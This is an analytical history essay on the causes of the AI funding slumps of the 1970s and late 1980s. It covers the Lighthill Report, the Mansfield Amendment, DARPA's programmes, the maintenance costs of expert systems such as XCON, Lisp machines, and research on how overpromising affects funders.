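Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and accounts of what followed describe a loss but give no figure. Bushell says British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly. An overview attached to the *Lighthill Report* describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, until a review in 1982 led to a new national programme. In a 1982 letter that Agar found, Lighthill claimed instead that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped" AI at Edinburgh, with Michie sidelined. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and two Cambridge colleagues had recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities the month before.

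Michie put the American AI effort at no less than twenty times the British one. If he was right, ending all British AI research would have reduced the two countries' combined effort by less than 5%. A British report could have caused a winter across the whole field only if American funders had also acted on it.

### The Mansfield Amendment

American military funding changed in these years, but Congress began the change before Lighthill started work. Haigh dates the law that tied ARPA's money to military needs to 1973, while the National Research Council dates it to 1969. Section 203 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), known as the Mansfield Amendment after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield, barred research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The law took effect on 19 November 1969 and matches Haigh's description, so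 his date is probably a mistake.

The strict wording applied only to money authorised by that act, which covered a single fiscal year. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441*, dated 7 October 1970, required only that a project have a "potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. This looser test covered Defense Department research money under the 1970 act or any other. Neither provision names ARPA.

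Neither provision reduced a budget by itself. The 1969 act authorised $450.2 million for research by the Defense Agencies, which included ARPA, and the 1970 act authorised $452.8 million. After inflation, this was a modest cut spread across everything the agencies did. Congress also declared in 1970 that the government should support more basic research and fund a larger share of it through the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency.

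Missed AI targets had little to do with this law. It arose from the Vietnam War and public concern about the military's influence on universities, and it applied to every science. Physics Today reported at the time that fundamental physics was among the most vulnerable areas. Some campus researchers feared that if they called their work militarily relevant, they would have to defend it to militant students. Many others welcomed the prospect of less military influence.

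Even if total spending on computing research stayed the same, the law could still hurt AI laboratories, including famous ones, because moving money between agencies changes who can get it. ARPA had supported large teams at a few chosen universities. The National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999) explains that the National Science Foundation relied on peer review, which suited individual projects better than large teams.

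ARPA's managers had also begun to ask for more tangible results. In the 1960s, the agency had set few targets for AI research. MIT's Project MAC, a large computing project, for example, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives. Lawrence Roberts, who became head of ARPA's computing office in 1969, set up a formal AI programme with its own budget line, which brought closer scrutiny. He and his successors had to justify the work by its immediate military use, and researchers had to submit interim reports.

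According to the National Research Council, Lighthill's criticisms led the US Defense Department to set up a panel on the AI programme at DARPA (formerly ARPA). The panel included leading AI researchers but raised some of the same doubts, and DARPA moved money out of robotics towards research with a military mission. This hurt SRI, which had done lasting work on planning and machine vision while building a mobile robot called Shakey. The American AI researcher Saul Amarel denied that Lighthill's report had any effect in the United States. The military-relevance rule and Lighthill's criticisms both counted against Shakey, so it is hard to say how much difference the report made.

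Missed targets do not explain SRI's case well either. Shakey's builders had produced real results, but their funder had changed what it wanted, so SRI could fall short of the new criteria without having failed the original ones.

### Speech understanding

In 1971 Roberts began the Speech Understanding Research programme. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had chaired ALPAC, advised against it. By Roberts's account, Pierce said it would be impossible to make a computer understand human speech. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund a second five-year project afterwards. DARPA's representative described the programme's end to the 1984 panel on AI winter.

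The programme had an unusually definite target, but it came in two versions. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Allen Newell, recommended a much easier target: a 1,000-word vocabulary on a restricted subject, with a limited set of speakers and no background noise. Both versions required the system to handle continuous speech, in which people do not pause between words.

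After five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, HARPY and HEARSAY-I, and the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated a third. SRI and another contractor developed a system, but nobody tested it. HARPY came closest to the advisers' goals and may have exceeded them. However, DARPA and the researchers had not agreed at the start on the details of the tests, and they argued about whether HARPY's results counted. Some researchers and DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. The agency ended it without paying for the second project, which at the same rate would have cost another $15 million.

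People disagreed partly because there were two versions of the target. HARPY could reasonably be called a success by the standard of the advisers' report, but it was only a small part of the system Roberts had wanted. J. C. R. Licklider, one of the advisers and twice head of ARPA's computing office, thought the programme had met its main objectives and that DARPA ended it because it had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". The computer scientist Mark Stefik thought the lesson was that imposing short-term goals on an immature field was dangerous in itself.

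Licklider's account doesn't fit well with the idea that missed targets cause cuts. If he was right, researchers met their written target and lost their funding anyway because their sponsor had hoped for something more impressive. Managers who thought the tests were flawed would say the researchers missed the target. Funding was cut whichever side was right, so the funder's expectations at the end probably mattered more than the wording agreed at the start.

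Speech recognition did eventually work, and the programme's own research contributed to it. James Baker developed a statistical method as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon under the original programme. In 1997, about twenty years after DARPA stopped funding that programme, the company he founded with Janet Baker released a dictation program for continuous speech. Its vocabulary of 23,000 words was more than twice the size of Roberts's target. DARPA had resumed large-scale funding in 1984, this time agreeing the tests with researchers in advance.

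### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

These cuts were real, but they affected different people for different reasons. Haigh argues that they did not amount to an AI winter, citing mainly the membership of the AI group SIGART, which nearly tripled between 1973 and mid-1978.

Membership grew faster after 1973 than before, which strengthens his case. It roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, growing by about 19% a year, and then grew by about 23% a year until 1978. General enthusiasm for computing does not explain this, because the Association for Computing Machinery as a whole grew by less than 50% over the nine years. By 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to the AI group. Almost a thousand people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. In his lecture *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh also points to the 1970s textbooks that brought AI into the ordinary computer science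 curriculum.

Some accounts from MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon describe deep cuts. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was then a student at Stanford, blamed the cuts on researchers making ever larger promises to DARPA. Haigh does not rule out such cuts, but the National Research Council reported that DARPA's AI funding for the three universities "did not cease or even diminish much".

That is significant evidence against deep cuts, but the Council's historians worked mainly from published histories and interviews with leaders of AI centres, and made little use of the funding agencies' own records. Their table of federal spending on AI starts in 1984. Their statement also concerns a university's total DARPA funding, which could hold steady while particular groups lost their grants. Carnegie Mellon, for example, lost its share of the speech programme.

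Inflation may account for part of the disagreement. American consumer prices rose by nearly half between 1973 and 1978, so a laboratory whose grant stayed the same in dollars could buy about a third less with it in 1978. An administrator would have seen no cut, even though researchers had less to spend on students and computers. Researchers also had to write more reports and defend their work as militarily useful, so they could have seen their funders as hostile even when their grants were stable.

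SIGART's membership could also grow without new research funding, because an individual could join for a small fee, while a research group needed salaries and an expensive computer. SIGART's bulletin later described American AI as a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and scattered people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Those people could join without receiving any AI funding. Students could also join in large numbers because they had heard about exciting work whose funding had since ended.

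If total AI funding had stayed the same from 1973 to 1978 while SIGART's membership grew as it did, funding per member would have fallen by about 65% before adjusting for inflation. Researchers would have faced much stiffer competition for grants and might well have remembered the period as a winter, even without a cut in total funding. The figures are also compatible with a moderate fall in the total, or with a rise.

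They do rule out the idea that people abandoned AI after Lighthill. The growth also makes a long, severe collapse in funding unlikely, since students notice when there are no jobs and recruitment would probably have slowed by 1978. To show whether there was a milder collapse, historians would need the yearly payments to each laboratory from DARPA, the National Science Foundation and industry, adjusted for inflation.

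## What caused the AI winter of the late 1980s?

By the early 1980s, AI had a commercial product in expert systems, which were narrow programs. Most companies that bought them wanted to save money on one particular job and had no interest in general intelligence. The slump that followed is the one Haigh accepts as a real AI winter, so it is the best available test of the argument that missed targets drive funders away.

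### How an expert system worked

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems, studied under Herbert Simon but gave up Simon's search for general methods of reasoning. His group instead wrote down what specialists knew about one subject, as rules of the form "if these things are true, do this". After the chemistry program DENDRAL, they built MYCIN, which helped doctors diagnose blood infections. MYCIN kept its medical rules separate from its inference engine, the part of the program that chose and applied the rules. The group could therefore remove the rules and leave an empty "shell" for other people to fill with rules about another subject.

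A "knowledge engineer" filled an expert system shell by interviewing specialists, drafting rules and running them on test cases. When the system gave a wrong answer, the engineer traced it to a rule and asked the specialist how to change it. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that Feigenbaum claimed a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a high-performing professional.

The best-known expert system in business prepared orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. Customers for DEC's VAX computers chose from a wide range of components, and some ordered parts that would not work together or left out parts they needed. Technical editors checked each order and wrote assembly instructions. In *R1 And Beyond*, DEC's Stephen Polit writes that these editors had become a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate their work had failed.

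*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the program John McDermott built at Carnegie Mellon to do this job, which DEC called XCON. The program took in a customer's order, added any missing parts, and drew diagrams showing the technician where everything went. Under one of its rules, if XCON was assigning devices to controllers and had an unassigned two-port disk drive and two controllers of the right type with nothing attached, it attached the drive to both. At each step, XCON compared its rules with the partly finished configuration and applied one whose conditions held, until the configuration was complete. A typical order had about 90 components and took about a thousand steps.

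XCON did very little searching. After each rule, it had an average of three rules it could apply next, and a complete configuration took a path of about 800 rules. An exhaustive search would have to explore 3⁸⁰⁰ paths of that length, or roughly 10³⁸². XCON avoided this because its rules' conditions were so specific that almost any step they allowed was certain to lead to a working configuration, if there was one. It had to try alternatives only when arranging modules along one type of data channel. Background knowledge had thus prevented a combinatorial explosion, in a subject small enough for people to write that knowledge down.

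The 1980 version of XCON had 772 rules. 480 were about configuring computers, and the rest held the general knowledge the program needed to apply those rules. In late 1979, six experts spent an hour or two on each of 50 test orders and found 12 errors in the program's knowledge. After John McDermott corrected the rules, XCON got all 50 orders right. DEC later said that XCON and a related system were saving it more than $40 million a year, a claim that helped persuade other companies to buy expert systems.

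### Why upkeep grew with the rules

XCON grew well beyond 772 rules. Polit reports about 1,000 after DEC's staff had spent roughly a year learning to maintain it, and 2,500 by about 1984. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) counted 6,200, about half of which changed every year. That is about 3,100 changes a year, or about 12 every working day.

DEC kept releasing new products, and a new component could require new rules and make old ones wrong. Corrections also added rules, because the usual remedy for a rule that gave a bad result was to change it or split it into two rules that distinguished cases the original had treated alike.

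Each change became harder to make safely, because a new rule might apply in a situation that an old rule already covered. As the number of rules grew from 772 to 6,200, the number of possible pairs of rules grew about 65-fold, from about 298,000 to about 19 million. Most pairs could never apply at the same moment, so the difficulty of making changes grew more slowly than this, but probably faster than the number of rules. In 1987, Soloway and colleagues still considered XCON's performance satisfactory, but they were concerned that it was getting harder to change. DEC was rewriting it in a new rule language designed to make changes easier.

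The work also required rare skills. Most of the engineers DEC first assigned to XCON were not AI experts, and none knew the language Carnegie Mellon had written it in. DEC eventually set up a fourteen-week training course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993) that the product knowledge eventually became too complex for any one person to maintain, so DEC divided the rules into modules for different specialists.

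By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, including overheads, the total was about $6 million, far less than the $40 million in savings. Many other companies were in a worse position, because the number of rules to maintain depends on how complicated the products are, while the savings depend on the number of orders. A company with equally complicated products and a twentieth of DEC's orders might have saved $2 million and needed nearly as many staff. DEC's success was therefore poor evidence of what a typical buyer could expect.

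### Where the money came from

Private money came in quickly. Peter Hart, who turned to expert systems when ARPA's money for SRI's robot project ran out, recalled that a new expert-system company seemed to form every week. He started one, John McDermott started another, and Feigenbaum helped to found three. Large corporations set up their own AI groups. According to McDermott and colleagues, Roger Schank told the 1984 panel that many of these groups consisted of people who had "read an AI book". Schank also told the panel that a DARPA official had complained of having more research money than researchers to spend it on.

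In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, and Feigenbaum warned Americans that it threatened their economy. In response, the United States, Britain and the European Community soon started programmes of their own. The figures below come from Garvey and, for the American programme, from the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

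| Programme | Planned budget | Stated aims |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | $500 million over ten years | New computer hardware and AI software for the Japanese society of the 1990s |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States | $1 billion over ten years | Machine intelligence and faster computers, with a pilot's assistant, a self-driving land vehicle and a naval battle-management system as applications |
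| Alvey, Britain | $500 million | A national computing programme in answer to Japan's |
| ESPRIT, Europe | $1.5 billion over five years | Joint European research in information technology |

The Japanese programme that caused so much alarm had a planned budget of $50 million a year, half that of the Strategic Computing Initiative. Garvey adds that it was basic research, with no plans for commercial products. Alvey and ESPRIT covered computing generally, so only part of their money went to AI.

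Thirteen American corporations also formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which hosted Doug Lenat's Cyc project. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that MCC gave Lenat 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Those figures may describe the whole consortium, because 400 people would have needed only five years to complete the 2,000 person-years of work Lenat thought the project required.

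DARPA chose applications for the Strategic Computing Initiative to interest the armed services: the assistant for the Air Force, the vehicle for the Army and the battle-management system for the Navy. The agency planned to advance speech recognition, vision, language understanding and expert systems together and build them into these applications. About 60% of the money went to industry. The plan assumed that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers were faster. The National Research Council thought the initiative needed fundamental advances in the technology, unlike the Apollo programme, which had mainly been engineering based on established science.

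### Buyers who could not maintain the systems

The commercial market began to fail when companies found that expert systems, which were meant to replace scarce experts, required them to hire scarce AI specialists, whose wages the boom had already driven up. Some buyers reported large returns, but others found their systems "brittle", John McCarthy's word for programs that a small change in knowledge or practice could make useless. In 1985, the US Office of Technology Assessment had called expert systems AI's first real commercial products, but thought that only "fundamental breakthroughs" would overcome their serious weaknesses.

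Customers were disappointed mostly because expert systems cost more than promised. A system could work as advertised on delivery and still be a bad purchase three years later. The word "expert" added to the disappointment by suggesting more ability than the programs had, and some users began calling them "knowledge-based systems" instead.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and let people retrieve any combination of it. Both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Researchers in universities and companies built impressive prototypes, start-ups with close ties to universities sold the software, and both technologies won Turing Awards, computing's highest honour. The expert-system market then collapsed, while relational databases became standard in business and Oracle, their best-known seller, became one of the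 most successful companies in the world.

According to Haigh, most companies struggled to develop the skills that expert systems required. That is probably only part of the explanation, because companies had to hire specialists for databases too. But a database specialist could set up tables that clerks then filled in for years, and the same skills worked for payroll, stock control and sales. A knowledge engineer had to extract rules from a different expert for each new subject and keep revising them. Nearly every company also had records to store, while few had a decision frequent, valuable and narrow enough to justify thousands of rules.

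Early forecasts for databases were also too optimistic, but databases kept their customers because they became worth more than they cost to run. Overpromising alone therefore cannot explain why the AI industry collapsed and the database industry did not, which weakens the simple argument that overpromising leads to a funding winter.

### Lisp machines

A second part of the AI industry sold computers. Researchers wrote most of their programs in Lisp, which John McCarthy had designed for handling lists of symbols. Lisp programs needed a lot of memory and ran slowly on ordinary machines, so two companies that came out of MIT sold workstations with processors designed to run Lisp efficiently. Other manufacturers followed. The machines were very expensive, and the National Research Council considered their market clearly tied to the Strategic Computing Initiative.

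The makers of Lisp machines lost their market to fast-improving general-purpose workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems. Software companies also began selling expert-system shells that ran on cheaper computers, so even customers who still believed in expert systems had a good reason to stop buying Lisp machines. The resulting collapse of the specialised manufacturers could have happened without any broken promises about AI.

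The failure of the Lisp machine makers made the wider slump look worse. They counted as failed AI companies, although some of their customers had only moved the same work to cheaper hardware. Their failure still hurt AI, because they had employed specialists and paid for exhibitions and advertising.

### DARPA's budgets and priorities

Haigh mentions Reagan-era budget cuts among the reasons DARPA scaled back its plans. The National Research Council's figures show a brief effect. Spending on the Strategic Computing Initiative, calculated as the difference between federal AI spending with and without the programme, fell by about a fifth, from $116 million in 1986 to $92 million in 1987, then recovered to $115 million in 1988.

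The changes in leadership lasted longer. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, calls Robert Kahn the programme's visionary and Robert Cooper its salesman. Both left in 1985, two years after the programme began. The book lists four more people who had led DARPA by the end of 1989, one of them in an acting role. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher, ran the agency's computing office until November 1987, when the mathematician Jack Schwartz replaced him.

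DARPA then turned to high-performance computing for what it called "grand challenges", such as weather prediction and scientific visualisation. Its leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet", a phrase Haigh quotes from Roland and Shiman. DARPA could make this change without deciding that AI had failed, because new managers often prefer new programmes and faster computers had been one of the initiative's aims from the start. But disappointing results would also have made AI easier to abandon.

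### The vehicle that did not arrive

The autonomous land vehicle is the clearest case of a missed target. DARPA had chosen it to show that vision, planning and fast computers could work together in a military machine, and Drew McDermott had imagined an AI winter that began with its failure. DARPA abandoned the project at the end of 1987. According to the National Research Council, contractors had trouble meeting the milestones of the initiative's major projects, either because the AI did not work well enough or because they could not fit it into a larger system. The council thinks these difficulties contributed to DARPA's move away from AI.

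That judgement supports the argument that missed targets cost AI money, but funding did not collapse immediately. DARPA's spending on AI rose in 1988, the year after it dropped the vehicle. Its speech recognition work was going well and kept receiving money into the late 1990s. DARPA also funded Carnegie Mellon's work on a vehicle called Navlab, which later became an important foundation for self-driving cars.

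The programme as a whole is harder to judge than the vehicle. Roland and Shiman found that even its veterans disagreed about its goals and achievements. Garvey quotes someone at a conference on the programme who already considered it a success because "We've got the money". American computer scientists later called the Fifth Generation project a failure, but Garvey argues that nobody held the Western programmes to the same standard.

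None of these products was general AI. Cyc was probably the project closest to that goal. It fell far short of its plan but outlasted many of the boom's narrow products. It stayed at MCC until 1994, when the consortium was breaking up, and then moved to a private company.

### How large was the fall?

American government money for AI was still growing when the slump is supposed to have begun. The National Research Council gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

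| Year | DARPA, basic research | DARPA, applied research | Other federal agencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 21.6 | 56 | 28 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 34.1 | 78 | 45 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 41 | 138 | 73 | 252 |
| 1987 | 44 | 135.5 | 77.5 | 257 |
| 1988 | 36 | 151 | 87 | 274 |

At the 1984 panel, Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected government funding to continue, and probably to increase, during a shake-out among companies. He was right about both for at least four years. He reasoned partly from his three years in a Navy procurement office, where nearly every project involving computers ran into trouble. The government kept buying such systems because enough of the important ones succeeded.

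DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell by 18% in 1988, a large enough cut for a university laboratory to notice. Civilian agencies increased their spending on it by slightly more than DARPA had cut, so the national total hardly changed. But a group that depended on DARPA could not assume that the National Science Foundation or NASA would replace its grant.

The 1990s were worse. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million a year in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a cut of 37%, or about 45% after inflation. This budget also paid for other computing research, and DARPA funded AI under other headings, such as an applied programme in intelligent systems and software that received about $60 million in 1995. So the agency's total spending on AI probably fell by the mid-1990s, but these figures are not enough to calculate by how much.

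Conference attendance shrank much more. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* puts attendance at the American AI association's 1986 meeting at about 5,100, and another published count is 5,334. The figure usually given for 1993 is 1,379, which would be a fall of nearly three quarters. Much of the 1986 crowd had come to do business, since 110 exhibitors filled 80,000 square feet. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, credits the expert-systems boom with increasing both attendance and the association's income. When salespeople and buyers stop coming, attendance can fall by far more than the number of researchers does.

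Company failures are harder to count. The Lisp machine business disappeared and many expert-system start-ups closed, but the National Research Council describes some that prospered. Gensym, founded in 1986, built a substantial business in intelligent systems. By about 1997, the North American expert-system market was small compared with what investors had expected, but it was still worth roughly $250 million a year, and more than 12,000 stand-alone systems were in use.

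These measures suggest that the winter came in two stages. The expert systems and Lisp machine businesses declined in the late 1980s, while American government spending was still rising. Public research money became scarcer in the 1990s, after the industry had lost its appeal and DARPA's priorities had changed. High upkeep costs and cheaper workstations explain most of the first stage. Missed targets probably mattered more in the second, because they weakened the case for AI when DARPA's new leaders were deciding what to support.

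### What was lost and what survived

The slump eliminated much of the market for specialists whom companies had hired at high wages a few years earlier, and many of them must have had to find other work. It also hurt the field's reputation. Barbara Grosz recalls in *Whither AI* that in 1993–95 the euphoria had gone, expectations from the boom remained unmet and researchers still worried about a winter. No Turing Award went to AI work between 1995 and 2010. Because people renamed their projects, it is hard to tell how much of the work ended.

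AI teaching continued to expand. In 1991, the two main American computing societies made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every computer science student should study, though they allotted it only nine hours of lectures. Haigh, who studied at Manchester in the early 1990s, remembers four AI lecturers, several postdoctoral researchers and a group of funded doctoral students. None of them had enormous grants, so they had less to lose than the laboratories that DARPA had favoured.

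The wider world did not follow the American and British pattern either. South Korea, for example, saw steady growth in these years. Haigh warns that histories in English have treated AI as almost entirely an Anglo-American project.

Many of the ideas survived in other products. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although changes in the rules on patenting algorithms account for some of the increase. Microsoft based the assistant in Office 97 on research that used probabilities to estimate when a user needed help. Customers did not think of the word processor as AI, and disappointment with expert systems did not stop them from buying it.

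Configuration programs also lasted, with better methods of maintenance. AT&T's product information changed almost as fast as DEC's, but Wright and colleagues stored it as descriptions of components and used software that checked new entries for contradictions. Orders for one type of telephone equipment had taken one to two weeks to reach the factory, and the new system could send them at the push of a button. Its method came from research that began in 1975, and Wright and colleagues knew of no earlier successful commercial system based on that research. The winter did not stop this work, which took about 18 years to lead to a product.

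Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the loss of faith in the dominant approach also made room for others. Researchers did more with probability and statistics, while work on neural networks continued under other names. Neural-network researchers had received little of the expert-system money, so its disappearance probably hurt them less. Their subject became the centre of the next boom. The AI Index (2018) reports that attendance at NeurIPS, a leading conference for such work, was 4.8 times as high in 2018 as in 2012, while conferences on symbolic reasoning, the tradition behind expert systems, grew little.

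## How does a missed target turn into lost funding, and when does it not?

A missed target leads to lost funding only if somebody who controls the money hears about it, holds it against the research and prefers to spend the money on something else. Short histories of AI often skip these steps. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) attributes the first round of cuts to hype, false predictions by experts and the grim conclusions of the ALPAC and Lighthill reports. It also wrongly says that both reports mainly targeted neural networks. ALPAC examined machine translation, and Lighthill complained mostly about robots and game-playing programs. Researchers who lived through the cuts and sociologists who study other technologies have offered more specific explanations.

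### Promises that could only grow

The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed the cuts on what researchers promised in their proposals. In a 1993 book by Daniel Crevier, quoted by Garvey, Moravec said that researchers' first promises to DARPA were much too optimistic and that their results fell well short. They felt they could not promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. By his account, people at DARPA eventually felt duped, decided to teach some of the researchers a lesson, and cut contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

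Researchers in this pattern can make steady progress and still disappoint their funder more each time. Suppose a group promises 100 units of progress in its first proposal and delivers 60. Each new proposal promises 20% more than the last, while the group delivers 10% more each time. By the fifth proposal, it promises 207 units and delivers 88, so the shortfall has grown from 40 units to about 120. A funder who compared the group's results with its promises would be angry, even though the same results would look good next to its earlier ones.

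Competition probably explains why researchers don't promise less, since a group that gives a cautious forecast may lose the grant to one that promises more. Overpromising continued long after the DARPA contracts that Moravec described. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to get money from investors. They also said that hype could harm their research, because people might expect or fear more than they could deliver. New long-term investment followed in 2020 and 2021, so routine exaggeration is not enough to make funders leave.

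Roger Schank gave a similar example from his own career at the 1984 panel on AI winter, in the transcript by McDermott and colleagues. Ten years earlier, a colleague had warned him that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could probably do it all in ten years. He had not, and he now thought that fifty years might not be enough. Yet he said this in the middle of a boom, as the founder of a new company.

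### From a company's AI group to the Pentagon

Schank worried more about other people's failures. He expected the poorly trained AI groups at large companies such as Exxon and Hewlett-Packard to produce less than their companies hoped. The companies' presidents would then complain to officials around the Secretary of Defense, rather than to the specialists at DARPA, about the millions they had spent. Schank thought big business had a large say in what the government favoured.

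If Schank was right, publicly funded researchers could lose their funding because companies were disappointed with AI, even though the researchers' own work was going well. He allowed that the technology and the people might both be good and just need longer than expected. But by the time the complaint reached the Pentagon, officials there could easily think the work was impossible when it was only late.

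Ron Ohlander of DARPA answered that government funding is hard to start but tends to continue for a while once it begins. The Army, Navy, Air Force and intelligence agencies were all beginning AI work of their own, so a complaint to one office would not have stopped all of it. He also thought the people in charge were level-headed and knew what the technology could do.

At first, events fit Ohlander's view better than Schank's, since federal spending on AI kept rising while the companies got into trouble. DARPA's support weakened only afterwards, in the order Schank predicted, but the agency's new managers and priorities could explain the decline even if no executives had complained.

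### Threats in place of promises

Researchers whose promises no longer persuade anyone can warn of a rival instead. Garvey argues that Edward Feigenbaum, the promoter of expert systems, revived American AI this way after the cuts of the 1970s. In 1981 Feigenbaum praised Japan's Fifth Generation computer project in an invited speech in Tokyo and called for more international collaboration. When he got home, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book arguing that it could make Japan the world's dominant industrial power.

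The threat of a rival can persuade a funder to pay for technology they doubt will work. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and will earn $5 billion if its goal is reachable. A funder who cares only about the expected return needs to put the chance of success at 20% or more to justify paying for it. Now suppose a rival will reach the goal if it is reachable, and a country without its own programme would then lose $15 billion of business. Taking part is now worth $20 billion if the goal is reachable, so a 5% chance is enough.

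Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, said in a review of the 1983 book that leading American researchers had claimed a quarter of a century earlier to be close to achieving what Japan now hoped to do. They had not delivered, but Western governments still responded to the Japanese threat with programmes of their own.

DARPA's 1983 programme promised a self-driving vehicle and other machines, so Garvey's claim that broken promises had left AI researchers unable to make new ones is too strong. The threat of foreign competition probably added to promises more than it replaced them. Such a threat can also fade for reasons unrelated to AI, as Japan's did when its economy slumped in the early 1990s. In 2018 Garvey saw China taking over Japan's role, possibly as a more substantial threat, since the Chinese government had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A government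 in such a race may keep funding AI after a missed target for as long as it thinks its rival will.

### One funder or many

American AI researchers also depended heavily on ARPA, later DARPA, their main funder through the first two booms. A laboratory in that position can lose its money because a new official has different interests. If each funder had a 20% chance of losing interest in a given year, a laboratory with a single funder would have a 20% chance of losing everything, while one with ten equal funders who decide independently would have only about a 3% chance of losing half its money or more.

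But funders rarely decide independently, because they read the same news, consult the same experts and watch one another. If the same failure would make all ten leave, the laboratory is no safer than it was with one. Having several funders protects a field best when they want different things from it. An army that wants a vehicle, a bank that wants to detect fraud and a science agency that wants to understand vision are unlikely to all withdraw over the same missed target.

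### How a hope acquires a deadline

Sociologists have studied how promises gain and lose support in fields such as biotechnology and energy. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that promises turn into requirements. A researcher says something may be possible, and interested funders, companies and users ask for details, which become specifications and milestones. They then judge the work against these and strengthen, revise or withdraw their support. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, describe how the same process can give researchers a protected, funded space before they have anything to sell.

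A vague hope is hard to disprove, but it rarely attracts enough money to run a laboratory. Turning it into a project with milestones helps secure funding, but also makes failure visible. Nobody could have called DARPA's vehicle late while it was only an idea that machines might one day drive. Once it became a funded project, contractors had milestones they could miss.

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe how people developing a technology need to inflate its promise, but also need to step in when talk about the future starts to damage reputations and investment. Their main example is xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people. They write that in biotechnology, failed expectations have sometimes badly harmed the credibility of whole professions and industries. By 2006 there was enough of this research for a journal editorial,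 *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006).

Disappointment does not always lead to lost funding. In *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), Van Lente, Spitters and Peine found that patterns of hype varied widely between internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. They concluded that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on the interaction between expectations of a single project, of the technology as a whole, and of the kind of society it could serve. An investor can give up on a particular driverless-car company and still expect driverless cars, or give up on driverless cars and still expect AI to transform the economy.

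Fuel cells, which generate electricity from hydrogen or other fuels, show how much these levels matter. Hopes for stationary fuel cells, which would power buildings, peaked in 2001 and then fell sharply, but development continued largely unaffected. People expected less of the technology but still believed in the wider ideas about future energy supply that made it seem worthwhile. There were also lasting commitments by then, such as regular conference series and €2.8 billion that a European growth initiative assigned to hydrogen projects for 2005 to 2015.

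Daimler and other carmakers had raised hopes that they would be selling hydrogen cars by 2004. Bakker and Budde's *Technological hype and disappointment* found that the later disappointment did the most damage where high hopes had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments. Their conference paper, *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, reports that after about ten years of hype, hydrogen researchers struggled to get funding, especially from private sources. Many blamed their own earlier overpromising. This is some of the best evidence from outside AI that overpromising can cost a field money, although the researchers' explanations don't prove that overpromising caused their funding problems.

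A missed AI target would cause a winter across the whole field only if disappointment spread from one project to AI in general. Galanos argues that this has often not happened because the people who invested in AI mostly wanted industrial or military uses and did not care about building artificial brains. If he is right about the funders, failure to reach general AI would disappoint researchers more than their funders. He also dislikes the word "winter", because it suggests that slumps must recur like seasons and because AI is a bundle of applications, many of which kept developing through the slumps.

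### How quickly should a funder lose faith?

A simple calculation shows how delay should affect a reasonable funder. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the funder gives even odds that a method can reach its goal at all. If it can, the funder expects success after an average wait of 1/*h* years, with the same chance in each year that success has not yet come. After *T* years, the chance of still having no success is e^(−*hT*) if the goal is reachable and 100% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the funder should now believe that the goal is reachable with probability

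e^(−*hT*) / (1 + e^(−*hT*)).

The promised wait has a large effect:

| Years without success | Belief after promising a 5-year average wait | After promising 15 years | After promising 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 27% | 42% | 46% |
| 10 | 12% | 34% | 42% |
| 20 | 2% | 21% | 34% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 12% | 27% |

Promising a longer wait protects a funder's confidence, but the funder also cares about the chance of success in the next year. In the first year, that chance is about 9% under the five-year promise and 1.6% under the thirty-year promise. A funder who insisted on at least a 5% chance each year would pay the optimists for five years and never pay the cautious group. Moravec's colleagues may have understood that a cautious promise could cost them funding.

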